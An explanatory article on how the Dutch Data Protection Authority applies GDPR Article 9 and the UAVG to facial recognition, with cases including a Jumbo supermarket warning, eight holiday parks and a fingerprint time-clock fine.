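# The Dutch Data Protection Authority on facial recognition in shops, workplaces and public spaces

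## What the AP considers prohibited

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch Data Protection Authority, holds that European privacy law forbids facial recognition outside the home in almost all cases. Facial recognition software uses a person's face to find out or check who they are. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data across the European Union since 2018, allows exceptions, mainly for consent and some security needs, but the AP interprets both narrowly. A Dutch shop, employer or municipality that wants such cameras must therefore show that an exception applies.

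The AP is an independent regulator that checks whether companies and public bodies handle personal data properly. Since 2023 it has also supervised algorithms and artificial intelligence in the Netherlands, according to DutchNews' *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* (2026). It can formally warn organisations and fine them. The largest sum it has demanded over facial recognition was from Clearview AI, which sells searches in a database of faces. The AP fined the company €30.5 million and added periodic penalty payments that could total more than €5 million, according to Out-Law's *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*.

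Aleid Wolfsen chaired the AP for ten years, while it worked out its position on shops. Geert Potjewijd, a corporate lawyer who had defended companies such as Meta and TikTok against privacy claims, succeeded him on 1 August 2026. Monique Verdier's name also recurs in the facial recognition cases. She was then deputy chair and explained the warning the AP had given a supermarket. More recently, board member Katja Mur has spoken for the AP on cameras in public.

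### From a face to a match

A facial recognition system finds a face in a camera image, measures features such as the distance between the eyes, and turns the measurements into a string of numbers called a template. In current systems a neural network takes these measurements, and many of the features it uses have no everyday name. Two photographs of the same person never give exactly the same template, because light, angle and age shift the numbers. The software therefore calculates how similar the new template is to a stored one and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold means the system misses fewer people but flags more strangers by mistake.

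In verification, a facial recognition system compares a face with a single stored template to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as a phone does when it unlocks for its owner. In identification, the system compares the face with many templates to find out who someone is. The supermarket that the AP warned had an identification system. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA issues Formal Warning to a Supermarket* (2021) describes how cameras at the entrance scanned everyone who came in and compared each face with a database of people banned from stores.

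The difference affects accuracy as well as privacy. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. A gate that verifies makes one comparison per person, so it will rarely make this error. A shop with a watchlist of 1,000 people makes 1,000 comparisons per visitor, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1%. With 2,000 visitors a day, the system would mistake about twenty of them for banned customers.

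### The two provisions

Article 9(1) GDPR prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data. These include data about health, religion and political opinions, as well as biometric data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *Aanbeveling nr. 01/2021 van 1 december 2021* (2021) points out that biometric data did not count as a special category before the GDPR. The Dutch government shares the AP's starting point. In January 2020, answering questions about cameras in a Jumbo supermarket, the responsible minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that Article 9(1) in principle prohibits such processing unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies.

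Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm" the unique identification of that person. A photograph of a shopper thus becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that makes unique identification possible, not merely because it shows a face.

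Both provisions leave questions open, and the AP published guidance on 2 May 2024 to settle some of them. The AP consulted on a draft before adopting the guidance, which is for privacy professionals and organisations considering the technology. It expects many of these organisations to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), an analysis of the privacy risks, before they begin large-scale processing. A&O Shearman's *The Dutch Data Protection Authority publishes guidance on facial recognition*, a law firm's account of the guidance, adds that an organisation must consult the AP before it starts if its DPIA leaves a high residual risk, which might often happen.

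### Unlocking a phone

The GDPR does not apply at all to what people do for purely personal or household purposes. This is where the words "outside the home" in the AP's position come from, although the test has little to do with the walls of a house. For people who use their own face to gain access to something, the AP attaches five conditions:

1. The use is private. Using the electronics of a mobile device to get into the applications on it qualifies.
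2. No employer or other third party imposes the face scan, and the user is free to choose another way in, such as a password.
3. The biometric data are in secure storage that third parties cannot reach, which rules out an external database.
4. The device itself holds the data, with state-of-the-art encryption.
5. Where the scan controls access, the technology reports only whether recognition succeeded.

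A phone that unlocks with face recognition can meet all five conditions. The template stays on the handset, the owner can type a PIN instead, and an app that asks for a face scan receives only a yes or a no. The same phone can fall outside the exemption if an employer obliges staff to open a work app with their faces, which fails the second condition, or if an app copies the template to its maker's server, which fails the third and fourth. Security Management, a Dutch trade magazine, summarises the phone example as a requirement that the user control what happens to the data.

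These conditions suit people who scan themselves. They offer little to someone who points a camera at others, and the AP is strict there too. In September 2026 it warned wearers of camera glasses that privacy rules apply as soon as they share or publish footage, even if they filmed it for themselves (Dagblad010, *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril*, 2026). That warning was about filming, not facial recognition, but it concerns the same exemption.

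### When a face becomes biometric data

Outside the personal sphere, whether facial recognition is prohibited depends on whether the data are biometric, and the AP splits the definition into three elements. The first is the nature of the data, which must concern bodily characteristics that belong to one person, usually for life. A face always qualifies. The second is the means of processing. A system that converts a face into a template and compares it with saved templates meets this element, and the AP considers both the saving and the comparing to be specific technical processing. A shop that only stores templates and has yet to search them therefore meets it too. The third is the purpose, which is the source of difficulty in most hard cases. The data must make it possible to identify someone unambiguously or to confirm an identity.

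The AP gives examples involving a shopping mall. A mall that compares its visitors with a database of templates of Dutch celebrities processes biometric data, even if the purpose is trivial and nearly all visitors match nobody, because the system can only spot a celebrity by trying to identify people. If the mall uses its cameras only to tell men from women, it does not process biometric data within the meaning of the GDPR, provided that the equipment cannot unambiguously identify anyone and the mall does not use the data for authentication.

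That proviso concerns what the equipment can do, even though it belongs to the element called purpose. A mall that buys a full recognition system and promises to use only the sorting function would therefore have trouble relying on the example, because its equipment can identify people. A mall that buys a simple counter would have a stronger case. The same distinction would apply to age checks, which Kathmann (2024), in *Motie van het lid Kathmann*, a parliamentary motion tabled two weeks after the guidance, named among the growing uses of facial recognition software. On the AP's reasoning, a camera that only estimates whether a customer looks over 18 sorts people into categories, whereas one that matches the customer's face with the photograph on an identity card confirms an identity.

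In 2024 Jumbo, which said shoplifting had cost it €100 million the year before, or about €1 in goods for every €100 spent, tried out software from the French firm Veesion in a number of stores. The software plugs into existing security cameras and alerts staff to shoppers who make "suspicious movements", according to DutchNews' *AI camera software alerts shop staff to possible shoplifters* (2024). Movements are behavioural characteristics, which Article 4(14) covers, and analysing them is technical processing. But a system that flags a hand going into a coat without identifying the person lacks the third element. Jumbo nevertheless ended the trial, Reul reported that December in *Jumbo ends AI anti-theft trial* (2024).

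People sometimes confused the two technologies. Social media posts in 2024 falsely claimed that Jumbo used facial recognition at its self-service checkouts, which Jumbo denied. Universiteit Leiden's *Bart Custers discusses fake news on facial recognition at Jumbo* reports that Custers, a professor of law and data science, told the news agency AFP that the law prohibits facial recognition in almost all situations. He also said that cameras raise even fewer problems if they show only silhouettes or heat patterns and nobody can identify the people in the images, because the shop then collects no personal data.

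The mall that counts men and women and the Jumbo trial probably both belong in a middle group. Their cameras avoid the ban on biometric data, but a camera that records recognisable people still processes personal data. The AP stresses in the guidance that the operator then needs a valid legal basis and has to comply with the rest of the GDPR.

### Does checking an identity count?

The AP's reading is most open to dispute where it applies the ban to verification. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as data that allow *or confirm* unique identification, while Article 9(1) prohibits processing for the purpose of uniquely identifying someone and does not mention confirming. One can infer that the legislature defined biometric data broadly but banned only one of their uses, the search for an unknown person. The ban would then not cover an entrance gate that compares an employee's face with the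 template on her own pass, since she has already identified herself by presenting it. Some comments in the consultation on the draft opposed the AP's view, and A&O Shearman acknowledge that the point had been ambiguous.

In the final guidance, the AP maintains that the ban also applies to processing that confirms someone's identity. Two other legal texts support this conclusion. Recital 51 in the preamble to the GDPR, which explains when photographs fall into the special categories, refers to technical means that allow the "unique identification or authentication" of a person, and authentication is another word for verification. Article 29 of the UAVG, the Dutch act that implements the GDPR, lifts the ban where processing is necessary for authentication or security. This exception for authentication would be largely unnecessary if the ban did not cover it. Neither text is decisive, because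 a recital is not binding in the way an article is and a Dutch statute cannot determine the meaning of an EU regulation. Still, the AP's reading seems stronger, because Article 4(14) of the GDPR includes the word "confirm" and so already treats confirming an identity as a form of unique identification.

*Beter beschermd tegen biometrie* (2021), an article from the Rathenau Institute, which studies technology and society for the Dutch parliament, called for the law to ban biometric identification in public space but to require only a licence for verification where that is appropriate. A traveller who shows her face at an airport gate to prove that the passport is hers knows she is being checked, but a passer-by whose face is compared with a watchlist may not.

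The AP's reading also has consequences for municipalities. Enschede made automatic face comparison compulsory at all its civil affairs desks, where residents collect passports but also register a birth or a change of address. Cameras there compare the visitor's face with the identity document to combat fraud, so all of these checks are verification. The AP had earlier called the lack of an explicit legal basis for such municipal systems a risk. Security.NL's *Kabinet wil biometrische scan bij uitgifte identiteitsbewijs wettelijk vastleggen* (2026) reported that the responsible state secretary, Van der Burg, said in reply to parliamentary questions in November 2026 that he would write the practice into law. Until then, municipalities use the scanners on their own initiative and responsibility.

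### Why the AP is strict

The AP's basic reason is that people whose facial template is stolen cannot change their face as they would a lost password or PIN (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Can I use facial recognition cameras as an organization or municipality?*, 2021). The AP also warns that facial recognition systems make errors, work less well for some groups and have often been trained on pictures of people who never agreed to it. It adds that people filmed by the cameras have no chance to consider whether they want this, and that governments may ask companies for the data they have collected.

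Such secondary use leads to the other large worry, that people can be followed everywhere. A person's face is always with them and can be seen from across the street. One shop's cameras record only that shop's visitors, but templates can be copied and compared, and a search service can link the places where a face has appeared. Clearview's customers could already submit a camera image to find out who was in it. This worry concerns the combined effect of many systems, which is perhaps why it matters more to a regulator than to a shopkeeper with one entrance and a list of known thieves.

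The guidance appears to stand as the AP adopted it. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Dutch Data Protection Authority guidance on facial recognition*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, records the adoption on 2 May 2024 and no later revision. Meijer and Brand, in *New chair of the Netherlands' DPA*, write that Wolfsen caused major controversies with an "ultra-strict" interpretation of "legitimate interest", one of the grounds on which a company may process ordinary personal data. The new chair, Potjewijd, might interpret that ground more generously. This would help the mall that counts men and women, but not a shop that compares faces with a watchlist, because legitimate interest is not among the exceptions in Article 9(2).

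## The security exception and the supermarket warning

A shop that compares every visitor with a watchlist cannot realistically ask them all for consent, so it needs another exception to the ban. Article 9(2)(g) GDPR lets an EU country permit, by law, the use of special categories of data where this is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. The law must be proportionate to its aim and include specific safeguards for the people concerned. The GDPR does not list which interests are substantial enough.

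The Dutch legislature used this freedom to create the authentication and security exception in Article 29 UAVG. The original 2018 text cited Article 9(2)(g) but did not repeat the words "substantial public interest". A shopkeeper could easily take it as permission, since stopping thieves is a security purpose. In the supermarket case, the AP read the two provisions together and required a substantial public interest as well.

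Parliament has since written that requirement into the article. Staatsblad's *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (2026), the amending act in the official gazette, permits processing for security purposes only as far as it is necessary for a substantial public interest in lawful access to certain places, buildings, services, products, information systems or work process systems. The senate passed the bill on 9 June 2026 without debate or a vote, and only Forum voor Democratie asked to have its disagreement noted, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Hamerstuk* (2026), the record of that sitting. Staatsblad's *Besluit van 9 juli 2026 tot vaststelling van het tijdstip van inwerkingtreding* (2026), a royal decree, brought the amendment into force on 1 September.

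### How the test works

In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2024), State Secretary Struycken described the amended article as a double necessity test. Processing must be necessary both for a substantial public interest and for authentication or security. A face scanner at the reactor door of a nuclear plant could pass both parts. The same scanner at the door of the plant's canteen would probably fail, because the safety of the reactor does not depend on who enters the canteen.

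An organisation therefore has to first identify the interest it wants to protect. Struycken's letter mentions processes in companies or sectors whose disruption could damage public health, the environment or the food supply. General safety, efficiency and cost savings do not qualify. Supermarkets are part of the food supply, but shoplifting rarely stops a neighbourhood from getting food.

If the interest is weighty enough, the organisation must show that it needs facial recognition to protect that interest and that no milder means would do. Recital 39 of the GDPR sets out the general rule that personal data should be processed only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means". The AP applied the same idea to fingerprints when it fined a company €725,000. The AP's summary of the investigation, *Samenvatting onderzoek*, describes how the company stored the fingerprint templates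 of 337 current and former employees, mainly to prevent abuse when staff clocked in and out. The company already had electronic key fobs for this. The AP concluded that the work did not require such heavy security and that less intrusive methods could achieve the same result.

The scanning must also be proportionate, meaning that its benefit must justify the intrusion on everyone the system scans. A measure can fail this test even if it is the only effective one available. If a shop could catch one thief a year only by scanning every customer, the scanning would be necessary for that purpose but almost certainly disproportionate.

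The organisation sets out its answers in a DPIA, which Struycken's letter describes as compulsory whenever an organisation uses biometrics. Its data protection officer, an independent internal supervisor, reviews the DPIA. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the AP. Under Article 36 GDPR, the AP then has eight weeks to advise in writing, which it can extend by six, and it can also forbid the processing. An organisation that passes every step must still keep the data secure and collect no more than it needs.

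### A power plant and a port

For years the AP gave only one example of a place that could meet the test, a nuclear power plant. The example comes from the explanatory notes to the UAVG. It made the standard easy to picture but gave little help to the many organisations whose security risks fall between those of a supermarket and a nuclear plant. PONT Data&Privacy's *The use of biometrics* (2020), an article from the law firm Loyens & Loeff, asks whether any situation between those two would pass.

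The AP's guidance of May 2024 gave the example of protecting hazardous substances that someone could use to make bombs. The guidance drew on a code of conduct for port companies that handle international shipping, which the AP had approved in 2023. The code does not give these companies general permission to scan faces. As Security Management's *AP geeft antwoord op prangende juridische vragen over gezichtsherkenning* explains, a company must first show in a DPIA why facial recognition is necessary and why a substantial public interest is at stake. Under the same code, a terminal that stores explosive chemicals might manage this, but one that stores bananas would find it much harder. Security Management's *Cameratoezicht* gives the protection of state secrets as another example.

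In all these places, a single intruder could cause a disaster or seriously damage the state, and the scanners mostly check staff, drivers and contractors. In a supermarket, a single thief does little harm, and the cameras scan the general public.

### The Jumbo in Alphen aan den Rijn

The AP warned a Jumbo supermarket in Alphen aan den Rijn. It did not name the shop in its announcement, but Computable and other trade media did. After several seconds, the system deleted the faces of visitors who were not on its watchlist. According to PONT Data&Privacy, a match set off an internal alarm, whereas Security Management's *Toegang op basis van biometrische gegevens* describes entrance gates that stayed closed.

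The case began with news reports. On 6 December 2019 the AP asked the owner for information, and on 8 December he switched the facial recognition off. According to the European Data Protection Board, however, he said in documents he gave the AP that he wanted to turn it back on. When members of parliament asked whether the system was evidently illegal, the minister for legal protection told the Tweede Kamer in January 2020 that this was for the AP to judge. *Vragen van het lid Verhoeven (D66) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020) asked why the government would not explain the rules to companies, and the minister answered in March that this was the AP's task under the GDPR.

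The AP took up that task on 5 June 2020 with a letter to the CBL, the trade association of Dutch supermarkets, setting out the rules for facial recognition in shops. The minister later told the Tweede Kamer (2021) that he knew of no signs that supermarkets had used the technology since. The Alphen owner had still not given up his plan, and the AP issued him a formal warning. Biometric Update's *Dutch grocer thinks loophole makes face biometrics legal in its store* dates the warning to 15 December 2020.

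The owner relied on both exceptions. He said he had told customers about the cameras, but the AP answered that entering a shop is not explicit consent. He also argued that a substantial public interest was at stake. Verdier replied that the law's only example was a nuclear power plant and that preventing shoplifting was "of a completely different magnitude" from preventing a nuclear disaster.

Article 58(2)(a) GDPR allows a regulator to issue a formal warning that an organisation's planned processing is likely to break the law. A warning carries no penalty, but an owner who then goes ahead can hardly claim not to have known, and the AP can order him to stop or fine him. A warning suits a shop whose cameras had been off for a year, but the shutdown does not fully explain why the AP imposed no fine for the period before 8 December 2019, when the system was running. The fingerprint company had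 also stopped and deleted its templates before the AP fined it. The AP may have treated that company differently because it had stored the fingerprints of several hundred employees for more than two years, but the announcement of the warning gave no reason.

### Scanning 10,000 people to find twenty

The Alphen system fails the first step, which requires a substantial public interest. A shop's wish to lose less stock is a private interest, even if the public also gains from less crime. If a court disagreed and moved on to necessity, the owner would have to explain why guards, ordinary cameras, security tags or reports to the police were not enough. He could correctly answer that a guard cannot memorise hundreds of faces, so the outcome of this step is less certain. Much would depend on the record of thefts in his branch and on what he had already tried.

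The number of customers matters when assessing proportionality. In an invented example, a shop has 10,000 visitors, 20 of whom are on its watchlist, and its system wrongly matches 0.1% of the others with someone on the list. This produces about 10 false alarms (9,980 × 0.001). If the system also recognises all 20 banned visitors, staff receive about 30 alarms, a third of them for innocent customers. If only two banned people turn up, staff receive about 12 alarms, ten of them false.

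Better software, with a false match rate of 0.01%, would give the shop about one false alarm instead of ten. But the shop would still have scanned 9,980 people it was not looking for, or 499 for every person it was looking for. Deleting their faces within seconds is a real safeguard because it limits what can leak or be misused later, but by then the system has made a template of each face and compared it with the watchlist. The AP weighed the matter the same way in its 2024 guidance. Biometric Update's *No facial recognition in supermarkets, says Dutch data watchdog* quotes it as calling facial recognition "a substantial invasion of the privacy of all visitors" that outweighs the supermarket's private interests.

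A DPIA could not have made the plan lawful. It can help identify risks and ways to reduce them, but it cannot turn a private interest into a public one. In a prior consultation, the AP also seems unlikely to approve a system that it has used as its standard example of what fails.

### The case for the shopkeeper

The owner in Alphen was worried about the number of thefts in his branch, and he said that the system also protected customers and staff. Staff safety is the better argument, because few people would call it a purely commercial concern to protect a cashier from a man who threatened her last month. A shop ban is of little use if nobody recognises him. Verdier's comparison with a nuclear disaster dealt only with shoplifting. The AP addressed the wider argument in 2024, when it included the protection of employees in its example of a supermarket that cannot rely on the exception, according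 to A&O Shearman. Struycken's statement that safety in general is insufficient supports the same conclusion. Neither statement rules out a stronger case from a shop with a record of serious violence, but that shop would still have to explain why a guard or a panic button was not enough.

A reader commenting below Computable's report raised a more basic objection. Nobody disputes a shopkeeper's right to post a guard at the door who compares visitors from memory with people who are banned, the reader argued, so why may a computer not help him? The reader also complained that the AP argued from other, future uses, such as building customer profiles, which the owner had never proposed. This complaint has some merit, because Verdier's remarks about people becoming "walking bar codes" were more about a country full of such cameras than about one entrance in Alphen.

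The comparison with a guard is incomplete because a guard remembers only a few dozen faces. A facial recognition system makes a template of every visitor, can search a list of any length, and stores the list in a form that the shop can copy to other branches. Article 9 applies to this technical processing, not to a guard's memory. Bart van der Sloot, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, reached the same conclusion as the AP without relying on a future surveillance network. In Security Management's *Gezichtsherkenning of pasjes en bluetooth*, he said that the technology was probably a disproportionate response to shoplifting.

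The strongest legal point in the retailers' favour is what lawmakers intended. PONT Data&Privacy points out that the legislature created Article 29 to avoid hindering the development of biometrics as a means of identification, and concludes that the strict test makes biometrics neither easy nor attractive to use. In 2018 the government told the Tweede Kamer that the exception also applied between employers and employees. Lawmakers therefore seem to have had more ordinary workplaces in mind than nuclear power plants, which very few employers run. In its summary of the fingerprint case, the AP also discusses only whether biometrics were necessary and proportionate for security, and does not separately check for a substantial public interest.

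The AP replies that a national exception cannot be wider than the GDPR provision that permits it, and that Article 9(2)(g) requires a substantial public interest, whatever Dutch lawmakers hoped for. This seems right. Dutch judges had also applied Article 29 strictly before the AP dealt with the supermarket. In August 2019 the Amsterdam court ruled that an employee of the shoe chain Manfield was entitled to refuse a fingerprint scan to access the cash registers, and the retail chain HEMA then stopped using a similar system.

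The argument about intent matters little in practice after the 2026 amendment, because the current text states the public interest requirement outright. The Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2022), the explanatory memorandum to the bill, describes the exception as limited to the purpose of lawful access. A watchlist at the door could arguably fall within that limit, since a person with a shop ban has no right to enter. A camera used to spot known thieves among the shelves would fit less well. In either case, the retailer would still need to show that keeping banned customers out of a supermarket is a substantial public interest.

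### What happened in British shops

In Britain, by contrast, the company Facewatch was supplying hundreds of shops with live facial recognition to spot alleged shoplifters by July 2023, and the regulator considered this legal, Rudl (2023) reported in *Mit Gesichtserkennung auf Jagd nach Ladendieben*. Britain kept the same Article 9 after leaving the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 expressly lists preventing or detecting unlawful acts among the purposes that can justify using special categories of data, if a substantial public interest makes it necessary. Article 29 UAVG has no such entry for crime, so a Dutch retailer, unlike a British one, must first connect shoplifting to a larger interest.

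At a Sainsbury's supermarket in Manchester, an alarm sounded seconds after a man walked in, and staff accused him of shoplifting. He had stolen nothing, but the facial recognition system had confused him with a suspect in its database, according to Gondola's *Vals alarm bij Sainsbury's*. WinFuture's *Ladendiebstahl* (2026) reported in November that false alarms kept occurring in British supermarkets and that innocent people had been banned from shops and struggled to get off the lists.

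We can't work out how often the systems fail from these individual cases without knowing how many people were scanned. With millions of shoppers, even very accurate software will produce some cases like the one in Manchester. They do show that a false match can lead to more than a second glance from a guard, because staff may act on it immediately and in front of other customers. Retailers can fairly respond that prevented thefts should also be weighed. Under the Dutch test, though, a large fall in theft would help show that the cameras work but would do little to show that they serve a public interest.

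### Catching those who do it anyway

A strict rule has less effect if nobody checks compliance. Dutch law does not require a licence for facial recognition, and in his 2024 letter Struycken declined to introduce one. He argued that the GDPR makes organisations responsible for their own compliance and that the AP or a court judges them afterwards. A shop that skips the DPIA and tells nobody can therefore run a system until a customer, an employee or a journalist notices, which is how the AP learned of the cameras in Alphen.

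PONT Data&Privacy wrote in December 2020 that the AP lacked the staff to tackle all improper use of biometric data. According to Security Management's *Forse toename camera's met gezichtsherkenning*, an undated item based on reporting by the radio station BNR, the AP was receiving a growing number of reports about facial recognition in public places and had no capacity to deal with them. In the same item, Lotte Houwing of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom said she also saw more signs of the technology's use, including in shops, cafés and restaurants. This seems to conflict with the minister's 2021 statement that he knew of no supermarkets using it, although he was speaking only of supermarkets and the two statements may date from different times.

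The AP has responded in part by informing companies before they buy facial recognition cameras. It asked camera suppliers and manufacturers which sectors were most interested, and these included shops, sports clubs, event organisers, transport companies and municipalities (Security Management's *Camera's met gezichtsherkenning*, also undated). In 2023 the AP set up a facial recognition team, which prepared the 2024 guidance.

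The AP's workload has meanwhile grown. Van Trigt (2026) reported in *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's* that the AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible privacy violations in 2025, 75% more than the year before. That implies roughly 7,700 in 2024. Cameras were a frequent subject, but by far the most complaints concerned people's rights over their own data, above all the right to see it or have it erased. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many shops scan faces, but it does show that the staff who would have to find out have many other matters to handle.

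The amending act of 2026 gives the AP another deterrent by requiring it to publish its decisions to impose administrative sanctions, unless the rules on open government prevent it. The AP must normally wait at least ten working days after informing the offender before it publishes. The company in the fingerprint case went to court to keep its name out of the public record and won, but this will be harder for a retailer that the AP fines today.

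## Consent at holiday parks and in workplaces

Most organisations do not protect anything as dangerous as a nuclear power plant, so in practice consent is their only exception to the ban on processing biometric data. Article 9(2)(a) GDPR requires this consent to be explicit and given for one or more specified purposes. Article 4(11) defines consent as a free, specific, informed and unambiguous expression of someone's wishes, through a statement or a clear active step. Under Article 7, the organisation must be able to prove it has consent, and people may withdraw it at any time.

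Consent is free only if people have a real choice and can refuse without being put at a disadvantage. The AP's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (2019), the decision to fine the company that had stored its employees' fingerprints, quotes guidelines on this from the EU's privacy regulators. Under those guidelines, consent is not free if there is any coercion or pressure, and considerable extra costs count as a disadvantage. A pool that let guests choose between a free face scan and a €15 wristband would therefore struggle to show that they had consented freely.

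Consent must also be specific. A guest who agrees to a scan at the pool gate has not agreed to let the park use her template to see how often she visits the bar. For her consent to be informed, she must know at least who is processing her data, what kind of data it is, what it is for and that she can withdraw her consent.

"Explicit" refers to how people express their agreement. The AP's *Beslissing op bezwaar inzake boete* (2020), its ruling on the company's objection to the fine, gives a signature, an email and a two-step confirmation as examples. Spoken consent is possible in theory, but an organisation would find it hard to prove that it met all the conditions.

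### Why a watchlist cannot rest on consent

Walking into a shop meets hardly any of these conditions. People enter a supermarket to buy food, and the notice by the door only informs them about the cameras. In the fingerprint case, the AP refused to infer consent even though the workers had actively put a finger on a scanner, so walking past a camera certainly does not amount to consent. The choice is not free either, since a customer who objects to the scan can only shop elsewhere.

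A better notice, or even a consent form at the door, would not make a watchlist lawful. The system has to make a template of a face before it can identify the person, so it cannot skip customers who refused. If 990 of a shop's 1,000 visitors sign a form, the system still scans the other ten without any legal basis, and the banned shoplifters are presumably among them. A second entrance without cameras would solve the legal problem, but shoplifters would use it to avoid being scanned.

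In 2021, when visitors to Dutch events also had to show coronavirus passes, organisers were considering face-scanning gates for people who had signed up in advance. The organisers disagreed about the technology, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch festival promoters split on face biometrics for event entry*. An executive at the software firm Compo said 25 events that year could have used it, but local officials had raised objections. A manager at Mojo Concerts thought face scans were unpleasant at entertainment events and contributed too little to safety. Five other organisations did not use biometrics or did not intend to.

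When the carnival event 11devande11de in Limburg planned to admit visitors by face scan, a member of parliament asked what would happen to people who looked into the camera by accident. In *Vragen van het lid Kerseboom (FVD) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2021), Minister Dekker answered that the organiser may process biometric data only from people who have consented, and must take measures to avoid capturing anyone else. He saw no reason, from the news reports, to think that the event was breaking the law, but left the judgment to the AP. An organiser could meet his condition with a separate lane and a camera that captures only one person at close range, but not with a camera above a crowd.

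### Eight holiday parks

The AP applied these rules to eight holiday parks that used facial recognition at their swimming pools and playgrounds, and published the results on 23 October 2024. It had begun the investigation after tips from guests, who were surprised to need a face scan where a pass or wristband used to be enough. The parks scanned children as well as adults. Under Article 5 UAVG, a parent or guardian has to consent for a child under sixteen, so a parent's consent to their own scan would not cover their children.

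All eight parks broke the law. According to Security Management's *AP tikt vakantieparken op de vingers over gebruik gezichtsherkenning*, which carries the AP's announcement, some never asked for consent or did not ask clearly enough. Some offered no alternative to the scan, and others mentioned one only if a guest asked. Parks also told guests too little about the facial recognition and their rights, and often left out how long they kept the data and who received it.

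Offering an alternative without telling guests about it is almost as bad as offering none, because guests who think the scan is compulsory are not choosing it. Verdier considered the violations very serious. She pointed out that guests had already paid for a holiday with a pool when they learned that they had to hand over their data to swim. Families who hear about the scan before booking can choose another park, but those who find out at the gate, with their children ready to swim, will probably give in.

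Seven parks changed their practice under pressure from the AP. The AP ordered the eighth to do so by early December, and Verdier said that a fine or a periodic penalty payment might follow if it did not. The AP withheld the parks' names for legal reasons but said that different companies were involved, according to DutchNews' *Holiday resorts wrong to use facial recognition for access* (2024). The AP's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024*, published in March 2025, called facial recognition a high priority. Its account of that work did not mention the parks or a sanction against the eighth, so it is unclear whether that park met the deadline.

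### What a lawful pool gate would look like

The AP did not tell the parks to remove their cameras. It accepts facial recognition at a pool if guests give explicit consent and can also get in another way, such as with a pass or a wristband.

A park could give every guest a wristband at check-in and offer the face scan as an option. Guests who want the scan would read a short explanation of who stores the face template, how long they keep it and who else receives it, and then sign for themselves and their young children. The wristband would be free and give access to the same pool at the same hours, with no longer a queue. The camera would stay off until someone who had signed up stepped into its lane, and the park would delete the template when the guest left or withdrew consent.

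A gate that accepts either a face scan or a wristband would please guests who dislike carrying a wristband, but it would help the park much less. In PONT Data&Privacy's *Campings gebruiken vaker gezichtsherkenning*, campsite owner Sandy Troost explains that she introduced face scans to keep outsiders from crowding her guests out of the pool. She had considered wristbands, but people can pass them on to others. Her reason is sensible, and the guests who spoke to RTL News were positive about the scan. But if guests can choose, one who wants to let a friend in will choose the wristband. The scan would have to be compulsory to prevent this, and then consent would no longer be free. A photograph on the pass that an attendant can check would solve most of the problem without biometric data.

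In his answers about the carnival event, Dekker added that even with valid consent, an organiser must check whether it could reach its goal with less data. A park that wants to keep outsiders away would struggle to justify facial recognition, because staff can check passes instead. It would have a better case if it wanted to let guests swim without carrying anything, which a wristband cannot achieve.

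### Why employees can rarely consent

Refusing a face scan may be awkward for a holidaymaker at the gate, but an employee who refuses may fear losing a contract or a promotion. According to the guidelines that the AP quotes, employees are therefore unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. Under the same guidelines, an employer may in exceptional circumstances be able to show that staff consented freely, if neither agreeing nor refusing had any adverse effect on them.

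The AP's main case on this, against the company with the time clocks, concerned fingerprints rather than faces. The AP imposed the widely reported €725,000 fine in December 2019, announced it in April 2020 and cut it to €50,000 in November 2020. It upheld its finding of a violation in full and reduced the fine only because the coronavirus pandemic had damaged the company's finances.

The company wanted to stop workers from clocking in for absent colleagues, which had happened regularly. From 2017 each worker gave prints of two fingers, and the system stored four templates per worker. The AP's inspectors calculated the figure of 337 people from the 1,348 templates they found in a folder. Only 160 of these people still had active templates in the time clock. The company had kept the other people's templates without needing them.

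The company argued that the tag had always been available, that nobody had objected and that many workers found the tag inconvenient. Inside Privacy's *Dutch Supervisory Authority Fines Company for Processing Biometric Data of Employees*, a law firm's account, also describes the staff as free to choose how they signed in. This is the best point in the company's favour, but the choice came too late. The company took fingerprints when people joined, so it already had workers' templates in its system before they chose how to sign in.

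Someone at the company told inspectors that workers who refused the fingerprint scan had to talk to the director, and that the few who had this talk gave their fingerprints afterwards. The company later denied that it required such talks. Several workers said the scan was compulsory, and others said it had surprised them. Two said they had agreed orally, but one could not remember what information was given and the other said there was none. The director did not know whether anyone had asked for consent.

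At the hearing, the company said it had announced the scanners in a New Year's speech and in the staff magazine. To the AP, this suggested that the employer had made the decision alone and that workers would see the scan as an obligation, which is the opposite of consent. The company had also relied on its supplier's assurance that an optional scan was legal. The AP answered that a firm with a commercial interest in selling scanners is not an independent adviser.

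The company also asked why the AP had given a supermarket, apparently the one in Alphen, only a warning. The AP replied that the supermarket had wanted to protect staff, customers and property by keeping out thieves whom the police had repeatedly arrested. It added that shoplifting often involves violence. Recording working hours had no comparable purpose. The AP considered both systems unlawful, but the supermarket's purpose led to a lighter sanction.

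### From fingers to faces

The reasoning also applies to facial recognition, because very little of it is specific to fingerprints. Article 4(14) GDPR names both facial images and fingerprint data as examples of biometric data. Both kinds of system turn a part of the body into a template, and the AP rejected the company's claim that nobody could trace such a code back to a worker. Employees are also equally dependent on their employer with either system. If anything, consent to a face scan needs more care, because a camera can capture the face of a colleague who refused and is merely walking by, while a fingerprint scanner works only when someone touches it.

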